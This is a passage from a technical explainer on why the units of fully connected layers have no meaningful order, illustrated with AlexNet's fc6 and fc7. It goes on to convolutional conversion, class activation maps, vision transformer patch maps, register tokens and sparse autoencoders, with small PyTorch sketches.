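The second line holds because ReLU applies the same rule to each entry separately, so permuting the entries before ReLU gives the same result as permuting them after. Each row of $W_1$ contains one unit's incoming weights and each column of $W_2$ contains one unit's outgoing weights, so reordering the units means reordering these rows and columns in the same way.

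The table shows three hidden units and one output.

| | Activations | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.2, 3.0, 0 | 1, 2, −1 | 0.2 + 6.0 + 0 = 6.2 |
| Units moved with their weights | 3.0, 0, 0.2 | 2, −1, 1 | 6.0 + 0 + 0.2 = 6.2 |
| Activations moved alone | 3.0, 0, 0.2 | 1, 2, −1 | 3.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.8 |

As the last row shows, a program that shuffles a trained network's activations must also reorder the weights to match. The sketch below randomly shuffles the fc6 units of torchvision's AlexNet along with their weights, then compares the network's 1,000 outputs before and after.

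```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import alexnet, AlexNet_Weights

net = alexnet(weights=AlexNet_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
fc6, fc7 = net.classifier[1], net.classifier[4]
x = torch.randn(1, 3, 224, 224)
order = torch.randperm(4096)

with torch.no_grad():
    before = net(x)
    fc6.weight.copy_(fc6.weight[order])
    fc6.bias.copy_(fc6.bias[order])
    fc7.weight.copy_(fc7.weight[:, order])
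    after = net(x)

print((before - after).abs().max())
```

The difference should be tiny but may not be exactly zero, because a computer rounds as it adds and the new order can change the rounding.

This freedom is called permutation symmetry. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) state it for any nonlinearity, not just ReLU, that applies the same function to each unit separately, and they credit the result to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who published it in 1990. Deeper networks have the same symmetry in each pair of adjacent layers. So do transformers, whose attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side) can also be reordered.

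According to Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Hecht-Nielsen's paper began a search for all the changes to a network's weights that leave its output unchanged. In a tanh network, besides reordering units, one can flip the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. The two sign changes cancel because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) studied both operations in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, and Farrugia-Roberts credits them with showing that every sufficiently smooth symmetry of a tanh network is a combination of the two.

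Units in a ReLU network can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that some ReLU networks have further symmetries. For example, if a unit is always inactive and stays so under small changes to its weights, those changes do not affect the output. These symmetries give more ways to write the same network, but none of them determines an order for the units.

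### The number of equivalent orders

A layer of $n$ units can be ordered in $n!$ ways. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the 4,096 units of fc6 have 4,096!, or about $10^{13{,}019}$. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, multiply these numbers over all the hidden layers, because each layer can be reordered independently. For fc6 and fc7 together, the product is about $10^{26{,}039}$. This count applies when no two units in a layer have exactly the same incoming weights and bias.

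A 64 × 64 picture of fc6 shows its units in one of many possible orders. Unit 0 is in the top left corner because the program stores it first. The picture's width is also a choice. At a width of 64, unit 64 is directly below unit 0, but at a width of 128 the two are in the same row. If the picture has a bright patch in one corner, another equally valid numbering would scatter the patch across it.

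Sorting the units of fc6 by bias would make its picture reproducible, but neighbouring units would then have similar biases, and a bias does not correspond to any place in the photograph. Farrugia-Roberts describes a 1997 method for tanh-like networks that flips signs until every bias is positive and then sorts each layer's units by bias. This is useful for checking whether two sets of weights are reordered copies of each other.

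### Why training does not favour an order

The proof shows that all orders of the units work equally well. For fc6 and fc7, a two-step argument also shows that training is no more likely to produce one order than another. For example, it has no tendency to put all the units that respond to dogs at the start of the list.

Krizhevsky and colleagues drew each layer's starting weights at random from a single normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and started every bias in fc6 and fc7 at 1. Any set of starting weights is therefore exactly as likely as the same set with the units in another order.

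The second step concerns training itself. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases, $L(\theta)$ for the network's error, $\eta$ for the step size and $g$ for a reordering of the units. Reordering never changes the error, so $L(g\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The derivatives of the error therefore move with the weights, $\nabla L(g\theta)=g\nabla L(\theta)$, and

$$g\theta-\eta\nabla L(g\theta)=g\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

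Reordering the units and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step and then reordering them. This holds for any number of steps, so if the units start in a different order, training produces the same network with its units in that order. Since all starting orders are equally likely, all final orders are too.

AlexNet's weight decay and dropout do not depend on a unit's position in the list either. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step. Dropout, which Krizhevsky and colleagues applied to fc6 and fc7, sets each unit's output to zero with the same probability, 0.5, during training. Chen and colleagues point out that all the equivalent copies of a best set of weights lie on the same sphere. Reordering units and flipping signs leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so weight decay, which acts on that sum, penalizes all the copies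 equally.

Voss and colleagues (2021) state in *Branch Specialization* that a given feature in an ordinary layer is equally likely to end up in any unit. Units that respond to the same class should therefore be no closer together in the stored list than chance would put them, and unit 17 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. Grigsby and colleagues cite work suggesting that separately trained networks may still have similar weights once one network's units are reordered to match the other's.

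Reordering doesn't change any unit's activation for any photograph, so a single fc6 unit can still have a meaning that people recognize. The rotation test on conv5 was more disruptive because it mixed channels together, which destroyed most of the concept detectors. Yosinski and colleagues synthesized images that strongly activate individual fc6 units, and those images vary much more than the ones for conv5.

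### Channels can move, positions cannot

Convolutional channels can be reordered just as freely. A conv3 channel can be moved without changing the network's output if its filter and bias move with it and the input channels of every conv4 filter are reordered to match. Yosinski and colleagues accordingly describe the 256 pictures of conv5 as "simply and arbitrarily tiled". Channel 151 need not resemble channels 150 and 152, and only the layout inside each tile corresponds to the photograph.

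fc6 can be viewed as a convolutional layer whose filters fit in only one place, which gives it 4,096 channels with one position each. A 64 × 64 picture of fc6 is then a sheet of tiles like the conv5 sheet, except that every tile is a single pixel. The tiles therefore have no internal layout, and their arrangement is arbitrary, as it is in the conv5 sheet.

The order of channels has some effect in conv1 and conv2, because normalization makes channels with nearby numbers damp each other. Shuffling the channels would change which ones damp each other, and new weights in the next layer could not fully compensate. But normalization only links a channel to its neighbours in the numbering, so the channel's number still does not correspond to a position in the photograph.

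Positions inside a map are another matter. Suppose a row of four activations is $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ and the next layer has a filter with the weights (−1, +1), which computes the differences between neighbours before ReLU. Someone then swaps the two middle values, so that the next layer receives $y = (x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4)$. To produce the same results as before, it would have to compute the following:

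| Required result | In terms of the shuffled row | Values to combine |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2-x_1$ | $y_3-y_1$ | two places to the right, minus this place |
| $x_3-x_2$ | $y_2-y_3$ | this place, minus one place to the right |
| $x_4-x_3$ | $y_4-y_2$ | one place to the right, minus one place to the left |

Each position needs its own rule, but a convolutional layer applies one filter everywhere. A wider filter would not help, because the first row requires a weight of −1 for "this place" and the second requires +1. If a shuffle moves every value by the same amount, however, moving the filter's weights by that amount undoes it, apart from effects at the borders.

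A fully connected layer can undo any shuffle of its inputs, because it has a separate weight for each one. If $P$ now reorders the 9,216 values that go into fc6, then replacing fc6's weights $W$ with $WP^{\mathsf T}$ gives

$$(WP^{\mathsf T})(Px)=Wx$$

If we shuffle the pool5 values and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, the network is exactly as accurate as the original, even if the shuffle scatters the values of one channel among all the others. Without that rearrangement, the trained weights would give nonsense on the shuffled inputs.

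| What someone reorders | Next layer | Can new weights in the next layer restore its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conv3 channels | conv4, without a split into groups | yes |
| Positions inside conv3's maps | conv4 | not in general |
| Positions inside pool5's maps | fc6 | yes |
| Units in fc6 | fc7 | yes |

The third row shows where a map's layout comes from. Pool5's maps line up with the photograph because of locality and weight sharing in the layers below. The next layer, fc6, would work just as well if they did not line up, and removing or replacing it in the trained network would not change the maps.

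### Weights that can still be drawn

When a fully connected network takes pixels directly as input, people often display its first layer as a set of small images. This does not conflict with the proof, because the images show weights instead of activations.

In a network that reads handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixel images, each unit in the first layer has 784 weights, one per pixel. Drawing each weight at the position of its pixel produces a 28 × 28 picture. If a unit had positive weights along a vertical line and negative weights on either side, its picture would show a bright stroke, and the unit would respond most strongly to a digit with a stroke in that place. In the proof, $PW_1$ reorders the rows of $W_1$ but not its columns, so each unit's picture does not change, only the order of the pictures. The definition used by Brea and colleagues likewise lets the hidden units change places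 but keeps the order of the inputs and outputs fixed.

The spatial arrangement in such a picture of the weights comes from the known positions of the pixels. If someone shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way before training, a fully connected network could learn the task equally well, because the argument about random starting weights and training steps also applies to its inputs. The weights would look like noise until the viewer restored the original pixel order.

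A layer's inputs therefore determine whether its weights can be drawn, and its own units determine whether its activations can be. In the example network, often only one of the two can be drawn.

| Layer | Arrangement of one unit's incoming weights | Arrangement of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected layer on pixels | the pixel grid | arbitrary list |
| fc6 | 256 grids of 6 × 6, in arbitrary order | arbitrary list |
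| fc7 | arbitrary list | arbitrary list |
| fc8 | arbitrary list | list of named classes |

An fc6 unit's 9,216 weights could be drawn as 256 pictures of 6 × 6, one for each pool5 channel. A bright upper left corner in one picture would mean that the unit's activation rises when that channel is active at the upper left of the photograph. The pictures would be hard to interpret without knowing what each channel responds to. The weights of an fc7 unit cannot be drawn this way, because its inputs are fc6 units, which have no spatial arrangement.

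### Filter groups in AlexNet

The argument about training assumes that every unit in a layer has the same possible connections. AlexNet's split across two processors breaks this assumption, because each conv2 filter takes input from only one of two groups of 48 conv1 channels.

After training, the group of filters on one processor was largely insensitive to colour and responded to striped edge patterns, while the group on the other mostly responded to colours. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that this happened in every run, whatever the starting weights, although which processor got the colour filters could vary. A filter's group is therefore informative, but its position within the group is still arbitrary, apart from the effect of normalization. On a 10 × 10 sheet of conv1's maps, the boundary between the groups falls after the eighth tile of the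 fifth row.

Voss and colleagues found the same division when they trained other networks with a split in the first few layers, including networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They tentatively attribute it to a feedback loop. If one group starts with slightly more colour filters, the conv2 filters above it receive more colour information, and training then favours conv1 filters that supply more of it.

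The division may also exist in networks without groups. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, a later ImageNet network, to find the main ways filters differ in what they connect to. The biggest difference separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. They therefore expected a network split into four groups to divide by fineness too. In a small network they built to test this, the four groups had fine black-and-white patterns, medium patterns mostly in black and white, medium patterns in colour, and coarse patterns in colour. A network without groups has the same clusters of connections, but the channels in a cluster need not be numbered consecutively.

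AlexNet's split matters less for reading a sheet of conv5 maps. Each conv5 filter takes input from only one half of conv4's channels, so a channel cannot simply move from one half of conv5 to the other. This cuts the number of possible orders from about $10^{507}$ to about $10^{431}$. The first 128 channels fill the top half of the 16 × 16 sheet, and the rest fill the bottom. The halves could differ as they do in conv1, but Voss and colleagues describe specialization in AlexNet's later layers as very subtle. They saw dozens of small clusters, each within one group, and found it hard to be confident that these were more than noise.

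Other networks show clear groups at greater depth. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 channels that respond to curves are in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. The probability of this happening by chance is below one in $10^{20}$. That branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which might by itself favour curves. Voss and colleagues doubt that filter size is the whole explanation, because the matching branch in the previous layer has the same filter size but specializes in colour.

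Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided a network like AlexNet much more finely. Its first layer has 32 streams of two filters each, and the streams merge in pairs from layer to layer until two remain in the fifth. Tamura trained 16 copies from different random starts. Their top-5 accuracy was only about 45%, but first-layer filters in the same stream tended to be similarly selective for orientation or colour. The difference in orientation selectivity between two filters grew with the number of layers before their streams merged. Streams with nearby numbers often merge early, so the numbering in this network does carry some information.

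That information is about connections, and it does not guarantee that the maps in a stream look alike. In one of Tamura's networks, both filters in stream 2 preferred vertical edges, but their responses to 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.62. The two filters had nearly the same stripes, but with light and dark swapped.

### What a plot of fc6 or fc7 still shows

Some properties of a list do not depend on its order. In any order, the activations 0.2, 3.0 and 0 have a sum of 3.2, a maximum of 3.0 and one zero. A plot of fc6 can therefore show how many units are active, how strong the activations are overall, and whether a few units dominate. Caffe's histogram of the positive values shows part of this directly, but in its line plot the viewer has to ignore the horizontal axis.

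Comparing the brightness of two units is riskier because ReLU networks have a scaling symmetry. If the incoming weights and bias of the unit with activation 0.2 were multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight of 1 were divided by ten, its activation would rise to 2.0, but its contribution to the output would still be 0.2. A unit that looks bright beside its neighbours may therefore have small outgoing weights and little influence. Weight decay partly constrains these scales during training by favouring smaller weights. Comparing the same unit's activations for different photographs is safer.

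Comparisons of whole lists work too, if both lists are in the same order. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how similar two photographs are to the network by the distance between their activations in the last hidden layer, which is fc7,

$$d(h,h')=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4096}(h_i-h'_i)^2}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the two lists. Changing the order of both lists in the same way only changes the order of the terms in the sum. For each of five test photographs, they looked up the six training photographs with the smallest distances. The matches for a dog or an elephant showed the animal in a variety of poses and were generally not close to the original pixel by pixel. The activations of fc7 clearly contain a great deal about the content of a photograph, and this method extracts it without any picture of the layer.

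The program draws each unit in the same place in every frame, so a viewer with a webcam can also watch the activations change over time. Yosinski and colleagues saw fc6 and fc7 flicker with camera noise this way, while conv5 was steadier. The class probabilities also changed when nothing from the 1,000 classes was in view, although the researchers had expected them to be low and steady.

They made this observation by watching the display and did not put a number on it. Part of a flicker can come from the display itself if the program rescales every frame, though this could not explain the changes in the class probabilities, which need no rescaling. A simple measurement would be the relative change from one frame to the next,

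$$\frac{\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of a layer's activations in frame $t$ and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The result is the same for every order of the units, so it would allow a comparison between fc6 and conv5, even though only conv5 has a layout.

The output layer, fc8, is also fully connected, but people can read it because each of its 1,000 units has the name of a class. The permutation symmetry does not apply to these units, because swapping two of them without also swapping their names would make the network label lynxes "tabby" and tabbies "lynx". Their position in a plot still has no spatial meaning, so the useful display is a list of the most probable classes. When Yosinski and colleagues showed their network a scene with a cat, the top two classes were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard".

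## Maps from fully connected weights applied at many positions

An fc6 unit has no map because its weights fit in only one place on the 6 × 6 grid of pool5, so the network computes the unit once per image. On a larger grid, the same weights fit in several places, and the unit produces a map as a convolutional channel does. The order of the 4,096 maps on a sheet is still arbitrary because of permutation symmetry.

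### Running fc6 as a convolution

One of Caffe's code examples makes this change to a trained network of the same design as the toolbox network. The program stores fc6's weights as a matrix with 4,096 rows and 9,216 columns. When the network flattens pool5, it lists the values channel by channel, and row by row within each channel. Cutting each row of the matrix into 256 blocks of 6 × 6 therefore lines up every weight with the value it multiplies, and the row becomes an ordinary filter. This rearranges the weights without changing the value of any weight or bias.

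Layer fc7 takes its input from fc6, which has one value per unit at each position, so fc7's filters are 1 × 1. A 1 × 1 convolution is a fully connected layer that runs separately at every position and uses only the channel values there.

| Layer | Weights in the original | Weights as filters | Output for 227 pixels | Output for 451 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | – | – | 256 maps of 6 × 6 | 256 maps of 13 × 13 |
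| fc6 | 4,096 × 9,216 | 4,096 filters of 256 × 6 × 6 | 4,096 single numbers | 4,096 maps of 8 × 8 |
| fc7 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 filters of 4,096 × 1 × 1 | 4,096 single numbers | 4,096 maps of 8 × 8 |
| fc8 | 1,000 × 4,096 | 1,000 filters of 4,096 × 1 × 1 | 1,000 single numbers | 1,000 maps of 8 × 8 |

The convolutional and pooling layers accept any input size, so they need no change. A 451 × 451 pixel photograph gives grids 111, 55, 27 and 13 cells wide, and a 6 × 6 filter fits into the 13 × 13 grid at 13 − 6 + 1 = 8 places along each axis. The cumulative stride of 32 gives the same answer, since (451 − 227) / 32 + 1 = 8. Each cell of the map corresponds to a box of 227 × 227 pixels, and neighbouring boxes are 32 pixels apart.

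The sketch below does the same for fc6 in torchvision's AlexNet, whose normal input is 224 pixels wide, so the larger photograph has 448.

```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import alexnet, AlexNet_Weights

net = alexnet(weights=AlexNet_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
fc6 = net.classifier[1]
conv = torch.nn.Conv2d(256, 4096, kernel_size=6)
x = torch.randn(1, 3, 448, 448)

with torch.no_grad():
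    conv.weight.copy_(fc6.weight.view(4096, 256, 6, 6))
    conv.bias.copy_(fc6.bias)
    maps = conv(net.features(x)).relu()   # 1 x 4096 x 8 x 8
```

Caffe's example runs the converted network on a photograph of a cat and prints the most probable class at each of the 64 positions. In the grid below, P stands for Persian cat, T for tabby, G for tiger cat, D for Pomeranian, C for Pembroke corgi, F for red fox and S for fox squirrel.

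```
G G T T T T F G
T P T T T T T G
P P P P P P T G
P P P T P P P D
P P P P P P P D
P P P P P P D D
P P P P D D D F
S S P P C C C F
```

The top class is a breed of cat in 49 of the 64 cells. The rest are foxes, dogs and squirrels, nearly all along the right and bottom edges. Cells with the same top class form connected patches because neighbouring boxes share most of their pixels. The dogs are presumably errors on boxes that contain only part of the cat. Each box covers about a quarter of the enlarged photograph, while the network was trained on whole images. According to Caffe's notes, such a network is not entirely suited to this use, and the maps of fc6 may be more useful than the map of classes.

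According to Caffe, the larger run produces 64 times the output in three times the time. The larger run saves work because the boxes overlap. Running the 64 boxes as separate crops would require computing 64 × 169 = 10,816 positions for each conv5 channel, while the larger run computes 27 × 27 = 729.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2015), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, made this conversion the basis of a method for labelling every pixel in a photograph. In their timings, AlexNet took 1.2 milliseconds for one 227-pixel image and 22 milliseconds for a 10 × 10 grid from a 500-pixel image, which makes the single run more than five times faster than 100 separate ones. The 1.2 milliseconds assume that the processor handles many images together. A single image on its own took 5.4 milliseconds, and by that measure the saving is nearly 25-fold. (The size rule gives 9.5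 positions per side for 500 pixels, but Caffe's pooling layers round up.)

Long and colleagues describe the resulting maps as equivalent to running the original network on separate patches of the image. This is only approximately true when the network uses padding. In a separate crop, the layers from conv2 to conv5 process zeros beyond the crop's edge, but in the large image they process the neighbouring pixels. An fc6 unit near the middle of the large image can therefore depend on its full receptive field of 355 × 355 pixels, not only on the 227 × 227 pixels of a crop.

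To label pixels, Long and colleagues replaced fc8 with a 1 × 1 convolution that has 21 outputs, for 20 kinds of object and the background, and trained the network further on photographs with outlined objects. The AlexNet version reached a mean IoU of 39.8%, and the VGG-16 version reached 56.0%. A cell every 32 pixels is too coarse for outlines, so they enlarged the maps inside the network and, in their best design, combined them with finer maps from earlier layers. They also considered running the network on every possible small shift of the photograph and interleaving the results. This gives a value for every pixel without interpolation, but at a stride of 32 it takes 1,024 runs if done naively.

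### Class activation mapping

Some networks can produce a map for each class without a larger photograph. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 in its last convolutional layer when the input is 224 pixels wide. It averages each channel into one number, and a single fully connected layer computes the class scores from the 2,048 averages. In 2015, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed how to recover a map from such a network, using a method called class activation mapping.

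Let $a_k(i,j)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at one of $N$ positions, and let $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ be the classifier's weights and bias for class $c$. The class score, before softmax, is a weighted sum of averages, and changing the order of the two sums turns it into an average of weighted sums:

$$y_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j)\Big)=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_c+\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k(i,j)\Big)$$

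The expression in the right-hand bracket is the score the classifier would give to the activations at position $(i,j)$ alone. A program can therefore apply the classifier at each position, as a 1 × 1 convolution, and then average the scores. The scores before averaging form the class activation map. The usual definition omits the bias, which raises or lowers every cell by the same amount.

The table shows two channels with four positions each and a class whose weights are 2 for channel A and −1 for channel B.

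| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class map, 2A − B | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The classifier computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 from the averages, which matches the average of the class map. The map also shows that the evidence for the class comes from the top left and that the bottom half is evidence against it.

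The averaging and the weighted sum can be swapped only because no nonlinearity comes between the averaging and the score. If the network applied a ReLU to the weighted sums, the last row would become 8, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 2, while applying the ReLU to the average would still give 1.

AlexNet's fc6 uses a different weight for every position in pool5 instead of averaging over positions, and two more layers with nonlinearities come before the class score. Class activation mapping would therefore require replacing the fully connected layers with an average and retraining the network. A later method, Grad-CAM, requires neither change. It computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each value in a channel's map, averages these derivatives over the positions and uses the result as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In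 a network like ResNet-50, the derivative is $w_{ck}/N$ at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, apart from a constant factor, the bias and the missing negative values.

One can also split the sum for an ordinary fc6 unit, before its bias and ReLU, into 36 parts, one for each position in pool5. This gives a 6 × 6 picture of how much each position contributed to the sum. But each cell uses different weights, as in a locally connected layer, so a viewer cannot compare the cells directly.

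### Unit maps in vision transformers

Vision transformers apply their fully connected layers at many positions by design. The network cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In ViT-B/16, a common model, patches are 16 pixels wide and each token has 768 numbers. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and two fully connected layers. The first layer has 3,072 units, and the second returns each token to 768 numbers.

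These layers apply the same weights to each token separately, as the converted fc7 does at each position. Each of the 3,072 units therefore has one activation for each of the photograph's 196 patches, and these form a 14 × 14 map. The cell at row 2 and column 9 belongs to the patch that covers pixel rows 32 to 47 and columns 144 to 159. The network classifies the photograph from an extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and so has no cell in the map.

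The cell belongs to a known patch, but its activation need not describe that patch, because attention moves information between tokens. For the token at patch $p$, an attention head computes

$$o_p=\sum_q \alpha_{pq}\,v_q$$

where $v_q$ is a list of numbers computed from token $q$. The weights $\alpha_{pq}$ are positive, add up to one over all $q$ and depend on the photograph. If nearly all the weight for a patch of sky falls on a dog at the other side of the image, the output for the sky patch consists almost entirely of information about the dog. The block adds the outputs of attention to the existing token instead of replacing it, so information about the patch itself has a direct route to later layers. Nothing in the architecture forces it to survive, however.

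Unlike convolution, attention can reach distant parts of the image even in the first layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced the vision transformer, found some heads in the lowest layers that already attended to most of the image and others that consistently attended to nearby patches. Attention also does not itself encode which patches are neighbours, so the network adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its position. During training, these lists come to reflect the two-dimensional layout.

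### Where the layout survives

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) drew such maps for ViT-B/16 in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* and found that most still matched the photograph. In one example, a unit in layer 5 was active on nearly all the patches of a gravel road but not on the lizard sitting on it. They call this match surprising because every patch can influence every other from the first layer on.

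They also tested the layout quantitatively. For each unit, they took the photographs that activated it most and counted a patch as active if its activation was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then blacked out a growing share of the active ones and counted how many patches still responded. If each activation depends on its own patch, removing half of the active patches should leave about half of the responses. The number of responding patches fell roughly linearly in every layer except the last.

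In the last layer, the maps no longer follow the layout of the image. A unit that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image. Ghiasi and colleagues then took the classifier normally used on the class token and applied it to single patches without retraining it.

| What the classifier receives | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| class token, as usual | 84.20% |
| class token, kept apart from the patches until the last layer | 78.61% |
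| one patch, average over all positions | 75.75% |
| one patch, best position | 80.16% |

A token from a corner of the photograph can thus be used to classify the main object nearly as well as the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues compare the last layer to a learned average pooling operation. They note that this contradicts an earlier suggestion by Raghu and colleagues that vision transformers keep strong localization throughout.

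*From Edges to Depth* (2026) supports the same view with a different measure, using linear models trained to predict object outlines and the distance to each part of the scene from the tokens of a ViT-B/16. The predictions were most accurate in layers 5 and 6 for outlines and in layer 8 for distance, and both became much less accurate in layer 12. For this type of network, maps from the middle layers are therefore a safer choice than maps from the last one.

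### High-norm patches and register tokens

In large vision transformers, some tokens stop describing their patches long before the last layer. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. They measured the norm of each token (the square root of the sum of its squared values). In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The tokens with these high norms tended to be in plain background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

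To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens.

| What the linear model predicts | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class of the photograph, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| type of aircraft in the photograph, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |

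The high-norm tokens contain less information about their own patches and much more about the whole photograph. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognize patches with little new information and use their tokens to store and process information about the entire image. A bright cell on an empty patch of sky may therefore contain no information about the sky. The effect appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, around layer 15 of 40 in the largest model, and after about a third of training.

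They fix this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which give the network separate storage. Registers start from learned values, take part in attention and are thrown away at the end. With them, the high-norm tokens disappeared from all three types of model they trained, and the maps became smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four in their main experiments. On one dataset, the score of a method that finds objects from patch features alone rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

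Adding registers originally required retraining the network from scratch. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds them to a trained network by training a copy of it without labels. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead finds the units that create the high norms and edits their activations.

### Patch features in long training

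A related problem appears during long training, and registers do not solve it. *DINOv3* (2025) describes DINOv2's successor, which has 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. As training continued, its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but its ability to label the parts of a photograph declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

Similarity maps show the decline. Each map colours every patch by how closely its token points in the same direction as the token of one chosen patch. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches formed a smooth region around the chosen one. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were similar to it too. The token norms stayed stable, so this was not the problem of high-norm tokens that registers solve. The patch tokens also became more like the class token, which suggests that information about the whole image was displacing information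 about each patch.

The repair, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself whose patch features were still good. Let $X_S$ be a matrix with one row for each patch token of the current network, scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ be the same matrix for the earlier copy. The training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\big\lVert X_SX_S^{\mathsf T}-X_GX_G^{\mathsf T}\big\rVert_F^2$$

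Each entry of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is the similarity between two patches, so the penalty is zero when every pair of patches is as similar as it was in the earlier copy. The tokens themselves may still change. Rotating them all by the same $Q$ leaves the similarities unchanged, because $XQ(XQ)^{\mathsf T}=XX^{\mathsf T}$. The penalty therefore constrains the relations between patches without fixing what any single unit responds to.

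*DINOv3* reports clear gains in labelling within 10,000 steps of adding the penalty, although the researchers added it only after a million steps. Earlier copies of the model from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well as the reference, while one from a million steps did harm. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the benefit also depends on model size. With a reference copy from the original DINO, a smaller model became much better at matching the same point in two views of a scene, while a larger one gained mainly in how well its deep layers preserved the appearance of each patch.

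### Sparse autoencoders

A transformer token may represent many more features than it has numbers, as in the earlier example of superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one, and it consists of two fully connected layers:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $v$ is a token and $z$ is a much longer list. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat v$ as close as possible to $v$, so the autoencoder learns to represent each token with a few active units. The same weights process every token, so each unit of $z$ has a map over the patches, with the same rows and columns as the transformer's own maps.

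These maps include any mixing between positions that attention has already done. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured this mixing in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. For CLIP-B/16, their autoencoder turns each token of 768 numbers into 24,576 units, of which about 30 are active. They cut two crops from each photograph, one shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically, so that the overlapping patches contained identical pixels. A convolutional map with a stride of one patch would shift by exactly one cell between the crops, apart from effects at the borders.

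For each unit, Ro and colleagues took the five photographs that activated it most and compared its two maps where they overlapped. They scaled each map to sum to one and calculated how far the activation would have to move, on average, to turn one map into the other. This distance, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, was small for most units but exceeded a threshold of 0.14 for 7,247 of the 24,576 units, or 29%. The researchers chose the threshold from the shape of the histogram, and a different choice would change the share. The unstable units, those above the threshold, were especially active on high-norm tokens.

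They then removed each group's contribution and trained a linear model to label the pixels of photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. The mean IoU was 25.87% with the full tokens, 26.02% without the unstable units and 11.65% without the stable ones. The stable group is more than twice as large, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, removing the 7,247 unstable units barely changed the mean IoU, which suggests that most of the usable spatial information is in the units whose maps move with the image.

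A stable map can still mislead a viewer about what its unit represents. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2 and found units that are active everywhere except on a particular object. These "Elsewhere" units are important for classification. If such a unit were inactive only on rabbits, its map for a photo of a rabbit in a meadow would be bright on the grass and dark on the rabbit, and a viewer could easily mistake the unit for a grass detector.

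Two units can also have nearly the same map and stand for different properties. In fine-grained photographs of animals, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found one unit for the presence of a pattern and another for its density, both active on the same patches. To tell such units apart, they change a unit's activation $z_k$ by a factor $\gamma$ and move the token accordingly,

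$$v'=v+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

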